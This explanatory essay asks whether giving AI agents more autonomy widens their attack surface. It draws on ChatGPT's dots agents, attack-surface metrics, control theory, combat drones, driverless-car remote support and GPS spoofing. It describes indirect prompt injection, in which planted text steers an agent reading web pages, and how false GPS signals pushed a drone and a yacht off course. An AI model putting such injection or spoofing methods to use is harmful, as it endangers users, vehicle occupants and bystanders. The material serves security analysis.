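# Does giving an AI agent more autonomy necessarily widen its attack surface?

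## Autonomy, attack surface and the claim that one widens the other

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking in information about its surroundings, deciding what to do next and doing it, without a person directing each step. Self-driving cars are agents in this sense, and so are the assistants that language-model companies sell to the public. All of them depend on information that an outsider may be able to falsify. Many writers on computer security conclude that giving an agent more autonomy widens its attack surface, which is roughly the set of ways an attacker can get data into or out of a system. Whether it necessarily does so depends on how one defines autonomy and measures the attack surface.

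OpenAI's dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations, are a current example. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported that OpenAI first offered dots only to Pro subscribers, in September 2026. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to the Plus plan, which costs $20 a month according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, noted at the launch that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Since December, dots can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords.

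To mislead a plain chatbot, an attacker had to get the user to paste in the misleading text. With a dot, the attacker can leave the text somewhere the dot is likely to look. If the text contains instructions and the dot follows them as if its user had given them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. In one use advertised in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This dot knows what the user bought, can file a request in the user's name, and reads pages the user did not write, possibly for weeks and without being asked to.

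OpenAI acknowledges in its help page *Elevated Risk labels* that some network-related capabilities introduce new risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), OpenAI also describes dots' protections against hidden instructions as reducing the risk without removing it.

### Four things that "more autonomy" can mean

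Autonomy is the degree to which an agent senses, decides and acts without a person directing or approving each step. People who say "more autonomy" may mean any of four changes, and a product launch tends to include several of them at once.

One is more input channels, which are the routes by which information or commands reach the agent, such as a camera, a radio link, a web page or the output of a tool. Dots gained a channel in late October, when OpenAI began letting users in the United States text them. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported that dots will soon have their own email addresses too.

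An agent's permissions are the data it may read and the actions it may take, and they can grow while its channels stay the same. A dot that could already read a shop's public pages reads the same pages after it signs in, but it can now presumably also see past orders and place new ones.

Supervision is the share of the agent's steps that a person directs or approves. OpenAI separates it from permissions in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the user sets permissions for each connected account and may also see an approval card before an action runs. A user could therefore grant wide permissions and still approve each use of them, or grant narrow permissions and let the agent use them without approval.

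How long an agent runs unattended is separate from whether a person supervises it, as the sign-in feature shows. The user approves a login once, and according to Xcelcor, the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A person supervised the decisive step, the login, but that one approval may cover hours or days of work that the person never sees.

Strictly speaking, autonomy covers only how much supervision an agent has and how long it runs. People add channels and permissions because an agent can do little without them. A chess program that plays against itself for a month is highly autonomous, but outsiders have almost no way to give it input. A chatbot with forty connected apps that stops for approval before every step has many channels and permissions but little autonomy. In commercial products, autonomy usually grows along with channels and permissions,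 so it is hard to tell from those products whether autonomy itself causes the exposure or only occurs alongside it.

Published scales of autonomy differ on this point. The best known, from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, nobody needs to take over as long as the car stays within its limits, such as a particular city. Level 5 has no such limits. The scale ranks cars by who has to watch and who has to step in, and doesn't consider how many sensors or radio links a car carries.

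*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of scale, with five levels based on an agent's abilities. Scripted chatbots without memory are at level 1, and voice assistants such as Siri, with a little memory and planning, are at level 2. Level 3 agents can plan, call tools and remember what happened earlier in a task. Level 4 agents revise their own strategies. Level 5 is hypothetical, and the survey's nearest example is the assistant in the film *Her*. An agent reaches level 3 partly by gaining memory and tools, both of which an attacker can use, so the claim that autonomy widens the attack surface is close to true by definition on this scale, whereas on the SAE scale it would have to be shown empirically.

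### Measuring an attack surface

The looser the notion of attack surface, the easier it is to say that something has widened it. A precise version comes from Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, who wanted to tell which of two similar programs is the safer choice. They start from the observation that most attacks either send data into a system or take data out of it. What an attacker can use for this falls under three heads:

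- Entry and exit points are the methods (the individual functions of a program) that receive data from outside or send data out. A method counts as an entry point when an outsider calls it, when it reads a stored file, and also when it calls another system and gets an answer back. A method further inside the program counts too if another method passes it outside data.
- Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as a network socket.
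- Untrusted data items are things in storage, such as files, cookies and database records, that both the system and the attacker can reach.

The definition is more than a decade older than language-model agents but fits them fairly well. In a tool call, the agent calls another system and reads the answer. The agent's saved notes and the mailbox it reads are stored data that an outsider may be able to write to.

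One could now count the items under each head. Manadhata and colleagues call this misleading, because a count treats all items as equally useful to an attacker. They weight each item by its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. The attack surface is then three sums, one each for the methods $M$, the channels $C$ and the data items $I$:

$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \frac{\text{damage}(m)}{\text{effort}(m)},\ \sum_{c \in C} \frac{\text{damage}(c)}{\text{effort}(c)},\ \sum_{i \in I} \frac{\text{damage}(i)}{\text{effort}(i)} \right\rangle$$

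A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, since an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire. In the paper's main example, a method scores 5 for damage potential if it runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, and 3 if it runs with an ordinary user's privilege. It scores 1 for effort if it can be reached before logging in, and 3 if it can be reached only by a logged-in user. So a root method that requires no login contributes 5/1 = 5 to the attack surface, while a method that runs with ordinary privilege and requires a login contributes 3/3 = 1.

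The example compares two open-source mail servers, Courier and Cyrus.

| | Courier | Cyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, weighted | 522.00 | 383.60 |
| Channels, counted | 3 | 4 |
| Channels, weighted | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Data items, counted | 140 | 126 |
| Data items, weighted | 72.13 | 66.50 |

Cyrus has the extra channel because it opens a separate connection through which users edit their mail filters. Anyone who judged the two servers by their open connections would call Cyrus the more exposed. On methods and on stored data, however, Courier has the larger surface. Many of its methods run as root, and Cyrus has none that do. (The counts printed for Courier's methods add up to 473.67, not 522.00, so there is a slip somewhere in the 2007 paper. Courier comes out larger either way.)

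Neither Cyrus nor Courier is the safer server overall on this measure. Manadhata and colleagues say the choice depends on what the buyer is worried about. Someone who fears that an intruder will gain control of the machine should choose Cyrus, and someone who wants few open connections should choose Courier. The same could happen with an agent. If a new version has one more channel but narrower permissions, its attack surface has grown in one respect and may have shrunk in another, so we can't call it wider without judging which of the two matters.

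Counts and weighted scores rank the mail servers alike, but a count misranks two file-transfer servers in the same paper. Wu-FTPD uses 44 stored files and ProFTPD uses 42, yet Wu-FTPD has the lower data score, 17.60 against 18.90, because more than half of its files need root access to read or write, so most attackers cannot get at them.

Attack surface also measures a program's design, not how well the code is written, so a large surface does not imply many flaws. If the code does contain a flaw, a larger surface means that an attacker can probably exploit it with less effort or do more damage with it. For example, the Sasser worm exploited a flaw in a Windows component that anyone could reach over the network in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Windows Server 2003 still included the component, but Microsoft had shrunk the attack surface by restricting access to local administrators, which raised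 the effort an attack required. The worm did not affect that version.

The scores depend on weights that are judgements, and Manadhata and colleagues tested the effect of changing them. The two file-transfer servers have similar numbers of methods, and their ranking on methods depended on the weights. Wu-FTPD scored higher when the damage scores for different privileges were close together, and ProFTPD scored higher when they were far apart. Of the mail servers, Courier scored higher under almost any weights. Some evidence supports the general approach. Of twenty experienced system administrators, 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. In 202 observations drawn from Microsoft's security bulletins, flaws in code with higher privilege had higher severity ratings, and flaws that needed more access rights had lower ones. But the team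 did not check its scores for particular programs against real attacks on them.

Even without numbers, the weighting distinguishes between two additions to a dot that a count would treat as equal because each adds one channel. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say that only the user can text a dot, so an attacker would first need the user's phone or number. An attacker would need almost no effort to use an email address that accepted mail from strangers, though whether dots' addresses will accept such mail is a design choice. On the 2007 scale, a channel open to anyone on the network scored 1, and one that required a local login scored 0.25.

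The measure has gaps when applied to agents. It has no term for time, so an agent that runs for a month scores the same as one that runs for a minute, unless it accumulates stored data. Its effort term covers only the access rights an attacker must obtain. Anyone can put up a web page, but an attacker must also get a language model to follow the instructions on it, and how hard that is depends on the model. Manadhata and colleagues also meant their measure for programs with similar functions, and a chatbot's functions are quite different from those of an agent that shops on the user's behalf.

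### What the survey literature establishes

Recent reviews of agent security assert with some confidence that more autonomy brings more exposure. Su and colleagues write that, as autonomy grows, "vulnerabilities not only multiply but become structurally entangled". They present this as the result of a comparison meant to quantify how threats change between traditional AI, language models on their own, and language-model agents. The comparison covers eight attack surfaces, including the user interface, memory, tool use and data leakage. Su and colleagues give each entry a label such as "low risk" or "high risk", with a short reason and references, and they label agents "high" on all eight surfaces.

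The labels may well be right, but they are expert classifications that nobody could recompute from data. The comparison also doesn't isolate autonomy, because a rule-based program and a language-model agent differ in the kind of model, interface, memory and tools as well as in how closely a person watches them. Measuring what autonomy contributes would require testing the same agent, with the same tools, with and without a person approving each step.

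Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) write in *SoK* that agentic AI "vastly enlarges the attack surface". They base this on a more systematic reading, in which they reviewed the full text of some 40 of about 100 candidate works and graded the evidence in each. The evidence for attacks through tools and retrieved documents was mostly peer-reviewed. One study they cite found 19 flaws that allow an attacker to run code remotely, spread over 11 software frameworks for building agents. That number is worrying, but Manadhata and colleagues distinguish the number of flaws from the size of an attack surface, and there is no matching count for comparable software without agents. The count shows that agents are open to attack, but not that each increase in autonomy makes them more so.

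The same review proposes measures that could settle the matter. In one of them, privilege-escalation distance, the analyst draws the system as a graph in which arrows mark which part can influence which, and finds the shortest path from any untrusted input $u$ to any privileged action $\pi$:

$$\text{PED} = \min_{u \in U,\ \pi \in \Pi} \text{dist}(u, \pi)$$

A higher number means more barriers between a stranger's text and an action such as a payment. The four components of autonomy affect this number differently. If the rest of the system stays the same, adding an input or a privileged action can shorten the shortest path but cannot lengthen it. An approval step can lengthen it if the step is on every shortest path, and removing the step shortens it again. Running the agent for longer does not change the path's length.

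*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) sorts agents into three tiers: those that reason, those that also act through tools, and groups of agents that work together. The scheme is built partly on the principle that every expansion of capability brings new threats, so it cannot also be evidence for that principle. The paper's treatment of indirect prompt injection is more useful. It places the weakness in the lowest tier, because a language model receives the user's instructions and text from web pages in a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. The harm occurs a tier higher, when the agent acts on what it has read. On this account, a language model that only summarises web pages already has the vulnerability. Tools leave that vulnerability unchanged but let an attacker do more damage through it, which is different from increasing the number of vulnerabilities.

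### Three readings of the claim

The claim that autonomy widens the attack surface can therefore mean at least three things. If the claim is that autonomy *must* widen it, a single counterexample would refute it, but a counterexample to one reading may not refute the others.

The plainest reading of the claim is that a more autonomous agent has more entry points. Anyone with the design documents can test this by listing the entry points before and after autonomy is increased. The list has grown for dots, with a browser first, then text messages, and email to follow. It need not grow for every machine, since a self-steering vehicle may not need the remote-control link that an attacker could have used.

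The weighted surface can grow even when the list of ways in stays the same length. Letting an agent sign in to a shop whose pages it already reads may add no new way in for an attacker, but it raises the damage potential of the existing one. The weighted surface can also shrink when the list gets longer, if the designers more than offset the new channel by cutting permissions or raising the attacker's effort elsewhere. Testing whether the surface has grown requires agreed weights, and the file-transfer servers show that the result may depend on which weights are chosen.

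What most users care about is expected harm. For each channel $c$ this is the number of attacks that people attempt, times the share that succeed, times the damage a success does:

$$H = \sum_{c} n_c \, p_c \, d_c$$

The damage depends on permissions, much as in the weighted surface. The number of attempts and the share that succeed depend on attackers and the current model, not on the design alone. Long unattended runs give attackers more chances to try, and so does popularity. Opening dots to a cheaper plan gave attackers many more dots to aim at, though it did not in itself change the attack surface of any single dot. A model that better resists planted instructions lowers $p_c$ even with every channel and permission still in place, and measured success rates differ a good deal between models and channels.

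Su and colleagues offer some formal machinery that bears on whether harm has to rise. They describe an agent as choosing a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, so as to collect as much reward as possible while the expected total of each kind of cost stays within a budget $d_i$ (a limit here, not the damage $d_c$ above):

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} C_i(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d_i$$

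Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward, $C_i$ the costs, and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later steps. New tools enlarge the set of actions, and memory enlarges the set of states. Su and colleagues interpret this as showing how risk escalates. Yet a larger set of actions does not by itself break any budget, because a policy that never uses the new tools is normally still available and has the same costs as before. In principle, then, an agent could gain abilities without an increase in expected harm. In practice, it is difficult to hold an agent to such a policy when an attacker has written part of what it reads.

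## Input channels that autonomy adds and removes

The best argument that autonomy widens the attack surface is that designers cannot foresee every situation, so an agent has to act on what it observes, and anyone who can alter its observations can alter its actions. Nobody could mislead an agent that took in nothing from outside, but such an agent would be of little use in a changing world. As an agent does more without a person, more of its actions rest on observations that nobody else has checked.

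Control engineers know the trade-off from much simpler machines. A timer that turns the heating on at six every morning works in an open loop, which means it acts without measuring anything, so it can't adjust to a cold day in May and can't be fooled by a false temperature reading. A thermostat works in a closed loop, which means it measures the temperature and acts on the reading. This feedback lets it adjust to the cold day, but it also lets anyone switch the heating off by holding a candle under the thermostat.

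### How much control depends on information

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller can gain by observing. They measure uncertainty about a system's state $X$ by its entropy, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Control takes more than a reduction in uncertainty, but it does require one, since nobody can hold a system in a chosen state while that state remains unpredictable. The limit is

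$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the drop in uncertainty that a controller achieves when it acts on observations. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the largest drop that any action could achieve without observations. $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the controller's state $C$ carries about the system's state $X$. Each bit of information from observation can therefore increase the drop in uncertainty by at most one bit.

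Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a two-state system, which one can picture as a lamp in another room. The lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and the aim is to have it off. The controller has a button that toggles the lamp, so pressing it blindly leaves the odds unchanged. A perfect sensor supplies one bit, so the controller can press the button only when the lamp is on.

| Control | Sensor | Information, bits | Chance the lamp ends up on | Uncertainty removed, bits |
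|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle button | none | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Toggle button | wrong 1 time in 10 | 0.53 | 10% | 0.53 |
| Toggle button | always right | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Toggle button | always wrong | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Off switch | none | 0 | 0% | 1 |

The last two rows matter most for security. A sensor that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right and removes as much uncertainty, but the lamp ends up on every time. The bound limits how predictable the outcome can be, regardless of whether anyone wanted it. An off switch puts the lamp in the right state whether it was on or off before, so the controller needs no sensor.

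Touchette and Lloyd's example concerns noise, but it also applies to attackers. An attacker who can set the sensor's reading and knows whether the lamp is on can decide whether it ends up on or off. This is sensor spoofing, in which a false signal makes a machine misjudge its surroundings. An attacker who doesn't know the lamp's state can still replace the readings with random ones. The readings then carry no information about the lamp, which is again equally likely to end up on or off. Jamming a radio link has much the same effect.

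In the proof, a reading rules out some of the system's possible states, which removes $I(X;C)$ bits of uncertainty on average. The controller then faces the remaining states as an open-loop controller would, so its action can remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ more. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a follow-up by Touchette and Lloyd, defines that term as a maximum over all starting distributions, because an action may remove more uncertainty from the narrower range of states left after a reading than from the original range.

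The bound also supports the premise about a changing world. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by themselves, adding some number of bits of uncertainty at every step. Unless an available action can counteract that growth without observation, the controller must take in at least as many bits per step to hold its position. The follow-up includes a simulation of this with a simple formula whose values jump about irregularly. A controller switched on at step 50 made small corrections that held the value close to its target. The irregular motion returned as soon as the controller was switched off at step 150. An agent in such an environment therefore has to keep observing it.

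The original bound concerns only uncertainty, which is a rough stand-in for what a designer cares about. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broad class of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). The original bound also covers only a single action, though *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions an analogous result for repeated actions on physical systems.

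### Forbidding untrusted input any influence

If attackers can exploit an agent's observations, a designer might prevent untrusted ones from affecting any action that matters. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) precisely defined such a rule, which they called noninterference. A group of users $G$ with a set of commands $A$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if nothing $G$ does with those commands changes what anyone in $G'$ sees.

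To check this, write down a history $w$ of everything that all users have done, in order. Then delete every step in which a member of $G$ used a command in $A$, and call the shortened history $p_{G,A}(w)$. Noninterference holds if each user $u$ in $G'$ sees the same output either way:

$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u\big(p_{G,A}(w)\big) \quad \text{for every } w \text{ and every } u \in G'$$

SRI, the research institute where both men worked, credits the idea with giving a formal basis to military rules that keep secrets from people without clearance. The same definition can protect integrity by keeping untrusted input from affecting trusted actions. Untrusted input is anything that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered. Let $G$ be outsiders, $A$ every means they have of writing something the agent will read, and $G'$ the services that carry out the agent's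 trusted actions, such as a bank that takes its payment orders. Under strict noninterference, the bank receives exactly the orders it would have received if outsiders had written nothing for the agent to read.

An example in the 1982 paper shows a drawback of this. If the commands to create, write, modify or delete a certain file do not interfere with a user, nobody can use those commands to tamper with what the user reads from the file. But if the file did not exist at the start, the system must keep reporting to the user that it does not exist, even after somebody creates it, so the user never learns its true contents.

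The same holds for the dot that prepares a refund request when a television gets cheaper. Suppose two histories differ only in whether the shop lowers the price on its web page. If the page may not interfere with refund requests, the dot must either file a request in both histories or file one in neither. It therefore cannot do what it was set up to do, which is to file a request because the price fell.

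Together with Touchette and Lloyd's bound, this gives the argument its strongest form. Let $T$ stand for the agent's trusted inputs. An agent that chooses its actions from $T$ alone cannot know more about the world than $T$ contains, so

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;T)$$

When only an outsider knows the relevant fact, such as a shop's current price, $I(X;T)$ may be close to zero, and the agent does no better than it would with no input. An untrusted input can't improve an action without also letting outsiders influence it.

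The restriction applies action by action, so a dot could summarise the shop's page for its user without the page affecting payments. Goguen and Meseguer also allow policies looser than complete separation, in which the designer chooses where to let some influence through. One lets two groups affect each other only through a designated channel, and another makes a command ineffective until an authorised user has granted the right to use it. They also don't assume that influence passes automatically down a chain, so a policy can let a web page influence a summary, and the summary influence the user, without letting the page influence the bank directly. Systems that enforce rules on data flow, and systems in which a person approves individual actions, build on such exceptions.

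### What the argument leaves open

An input can influence an agent without causing harm. A shop that displays a false price might cause a bot to prepare a refund request that the user or the shop's staff reject, which wastes a few minutes. That influence and the influence of a reading that determines whether a car brakes may each amount to one bit. Mutual information does not distinguish between the two cases, but Manadhata and colleagues' weighting by damage and effort does. If every action that an input can trigger is acceptable, it hardly matters who controls the input.

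Designers can also make some outside inputs much harder to forge. If a message must carry cryptographic proof of its sender, an attacker needs the sender's key or account to forge it. Authentication doesn't guarantee that the message is accurate, because a genuine sender can still be mistaken.

Some tasks need few outside inputs or none. If a designer can replace the toggle button with an off switch, there is no sensor left to protect. Touchette and Lloyd's examples of open-loop devices are a throttle and a hand brake, which do the same thing whatever state the vehicle is in. How much an agent must observe depends on both the actions available to it and how unpredictable its surroundings are.

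The argument's largest gap is that it compares machines that use feedback with machines that do not, while autonomy concerns who directs the machine. A remotely piloted aircraft also uses feedback. Its camera sends observations to a person, who sends back decisions. If onboard software makes the decisions instead, control no longer depends on either long-distance link. The aircraft needs about as much information as before, but it may receive it through fewer channels that an outsider can reach.

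### Drones that finish the flight without a pilot

Most of the small attack drones in the war in Ukraine have depended on a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam these links. A drone that loses its control signal and has no guidance of its own is likely to crash "uselessly into the countryside" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Engineers therefore began to add small modules, containing a chip, software and sometimes a camera, that can steer the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, though people still decide whether to attack.

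The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, based its account of these modules on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), around 10 to 20% of drones reach their target under manual control, compared with around 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. Units that used to send eight or nine drones at a target could often send one or two instead.

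These figures call for some caution because some of the people interviewed make such systems, and a strike counted as successful if it fell within a "reasonable radius" of the target. CSIS also credits the improvement both to helping unskilled pilots and to guiding drones that have lost their signal, so the totals don't show how much of the gain came from removing the radio link. Such drones were also rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them and built nearly 2 million drones in all.

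Use of onboard guidance has since grown. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without it. The newsletter Trench Art dates the first large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones, and describes the jamming problem as largely solved. That may be too optimistic, but the trend matches the earlier reports.

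At the end of the flight, image-recognition software guides these drones in place of the radio link. The drone already carried a camera for its pilot, so the camera may not be a new entry point, but software now acts on the picture directly. According to Euromaidan Press, some drones also navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, so they depend less on satellite-navigation signals that an enemy can jam or fake. The stored images are new data, but someone on the drone's own side loads them before take-off.

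The camera is probably harder for an enemy to reach than the radio. A jammer can affect any drone within range that uses the jammed frequencies, and its operators don't need to know where each drone is going. To mislead the image software, an enemy has to change how particular targets look. It has access to those targets, though, and camouflage and decoys are old techniques. CSIS found that the software can detect some decoys that fool the human eye, but that developers must keep retraining it as the enemy's evasion improves. Developers also encrypt the software, because the enemy gets a copy when a drone comes down behind its lines.

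Self-guidance can also fail without any known interference. The Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), describes footage of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Both armies had enough problems of this kind in 2024 and early 2025 that they put their effort into drones steered through a fibre-optic cable. Euromaidan Press reports that Russia introduced these drones in 2024 to avoid jamming. Like self-guidance, the cable removes the exposed radio link, but it does so without making the drone more autonomous.

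Self-guiding drones also keep their radio channel. The pilot usually flies the drone to the target area by radio, so jamming can still stop it earlier in the flight. The channel is still part of the weighted attack surface, but the enemy can do less damage through it because the drone no longer needs it at the end.

### Driverless cars and their remote staff

Autonomy has added an input channel to cars. A human driver can deal with a blocked street without consulting anyone. When companies removed the driver, they added remote staff whom the car can contact when its software has low confidence in what to do, and a link that carries their advice to the car. Cars may gradually need this link less.

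In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, was among the first to answer. The replies show that the companies give their staff quite different powers.

| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | give information and advice | makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
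| May Mobility | suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | not stated |
| Motional | approve a plan or suggest a path | moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | give limited, structured input | comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | give advice, change the path or destination, and in rare cases drive the car at up to 10 mph | not stated |
| Waymo | answer questions and suggest paths; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | finds a place to pull over |
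| Zoox | assess the scene and suggest a path | can pull over by itself |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph function outside training. Tesla described direct driving as a last resort, which staff can begin only when the car is stationary. Even so, an intruder in Tesla's system might be able to control a vehicle in ways that an intruder in Aurora's could not, because Aurora built no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator into its trucks.

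The link is hard for an outsider to reach. In their letters, Waymo and May Mobility said that the vehicle and the remote system verify each other's identity, and Tesla requires its staff to log in with a hardware device. May Mobility's system refuses expired commands, and Zoox's cars communicate over a private wireless network. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, but they suggest that an outsider would need far more effort to send false advice than to jam an open radio frequency.

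All seven companies also said that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026 casts doubt on this. According to the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the arms were still extended. There was no crash. Five other vehicles, none of which the NTSB describes as driverless, also passed the bus.

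No attacker was involved, but the case closely resembles the one-bit example. One wrong answer turned a correct action into an illegal one, and authentication could not have helped because the answer came from a genuine agent. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and refuse to drive into a cyclist, but it has much more difficulty checking the answer to a question it sent because its own software was unsure. Removing the agent would not necessarily have been safer, since Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after similar incidents with school buses.

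Delays in the channel can also cause trouble. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars treat such junctions as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that these requests piled up and that some delayed responses added to congestion. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that needed no confirmation would have been more autonomous and less exposed to losing its connection to that person.

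It is hard to establish how far self-driving cars have reduced their reliance on remote staff. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that every company refused to disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen materially, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, but these figures describe the mix of requests and don't show whether the total fell.

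A car that no longer receives remote advice relies more heavily on its own cameras and other sensors. It already had those sensors, so it gains no new input channel, and it loses one if the company removes the remote link altogether. But a passer-by on a public street may be able to alter what the sensors detect without stealing any credentials. A roadside attacker can affect only the cars that come past, while an intruder in a support centre might reach many more. In drones, self-guidance replaces a link that enemies can jam from a distance. Companies protect the remote link to a car well, so the car's remaining inputs are probably easier to reach than the one that autonomy removes.

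## How vehicle sensors are deceived

Vehicle sensors measure physical quantities, such as the arrival time of a radio signal, the delay of a laser echo or the brightness of a patch of light. Software then infers the vehicle's position or the presence of a pedestrian from these measurements. Each inference assumes something about where the signal came from. Spoofing makes that assumption false while the sensor and software keep working normally, so there may be no fault for an alarm to detect.

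A false reading has to pass through several more stages before it does harm. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces those stages for many published attacks. One attack hides an object from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. With laser points missing, the vehicle fails to detect the object, makes a planning error and crashes. But this happens only if the vehicle relies on the lidar more than on its other sensors, and if the deception is nearly continuous, works at close range and keeps up with a moving target. Many experiments end at an early stage, so a success rate means little unless we know which stage it refers to.

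### Satellite navigation

A GPS receiver measures when radio signals from several satellites arrive. Each signal carries the time at which it left the satellite, along with data on the satellite's orbit. Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light $c$ should give the distance, but the receiver's clock is wrong by some unknown amount $b$. For a receiver at position $x$ and a satellite at position $s_i$, the measured value is therefore

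$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b$$

The receiver has to solve for four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so it needs signals from at least four satellites. It calculates its position as if every signal came from a satellite. When the experiments below took place, civilian GPS signals had a public format and no encryption or authentication, so a transmitter on the ground could imitate them. A receiver that locks onto the imitation calculates a consistent but false position.

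What the vehicle does next follows from feedback. Let $e$ be its true distance from the intended path and $\delta$ the error that the attacker has added. The autopilot sees $e + \delta$ and steers until that sum is zero, so the vehicle ends up at

$$e = -\delta$$

When an attacker shifts a vehicle's reported position, the autopilot steers the vehicle off course by the same distance in the opposite direction. A more precise autopilot doesn't help, because it only follows the false position more closely.

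In 2012, Todd Humphreys' research group at the University of Texas at Austin deceived a drone with false GPS signals. *Drone Hack*, by Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, describes the test, which took place at White Sands Missile Range at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was an unmodified model of the kind that police forces use. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground, holding its position automatically, about 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals made the drone's estimate of its position drift, and the autopilot flew the other way to compensate. The drone took its height from an altimeter rather than GPS, but its software still used the GPS receiver's vertical speed, so it dropped when the false signals implied a climb. A safety pilot was on hand to keep it from drifting out of control.

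The team concluded that making a drone crash is easy but steering it precisely is hard. To steer it, the attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and estimate the autopilot's target position. This is one reason to be careful with claims that false GPS signals were used to capture real drones. Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone in December 2011, and an Iranian engineer said that false GPS signals had brought it down. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", since the drone should have been using encrypted military signals.

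A ship is slower, which gives an attacker more time. In June 2013 the same group went aboard the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), the false signals gradually overpowered the real ones without setting off an alarm. The electronic chart showed the yacht moving in a straight line, but its wake was clearly curved.

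Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* why the crew had little to notice. The false position drifted slowly at first, as if an ocean current were pushing the yacht sideways. Once the yacht was 200 metres off its path, the team sped up the drift, and at 700 metres they let the yacht continue on a parallel track.

The captain, not the yacht's autopilot, made each of these course corrections. He kept the displayed position within 200 metres of the planned path, but in doing so he steered the real ship more than 200 metres away from it. The attack worked despite this human control because he relied on the same false position that an autopilot would have used. Less autonomy would have helped only if it had brought in another source of information, such as a view of the coast.

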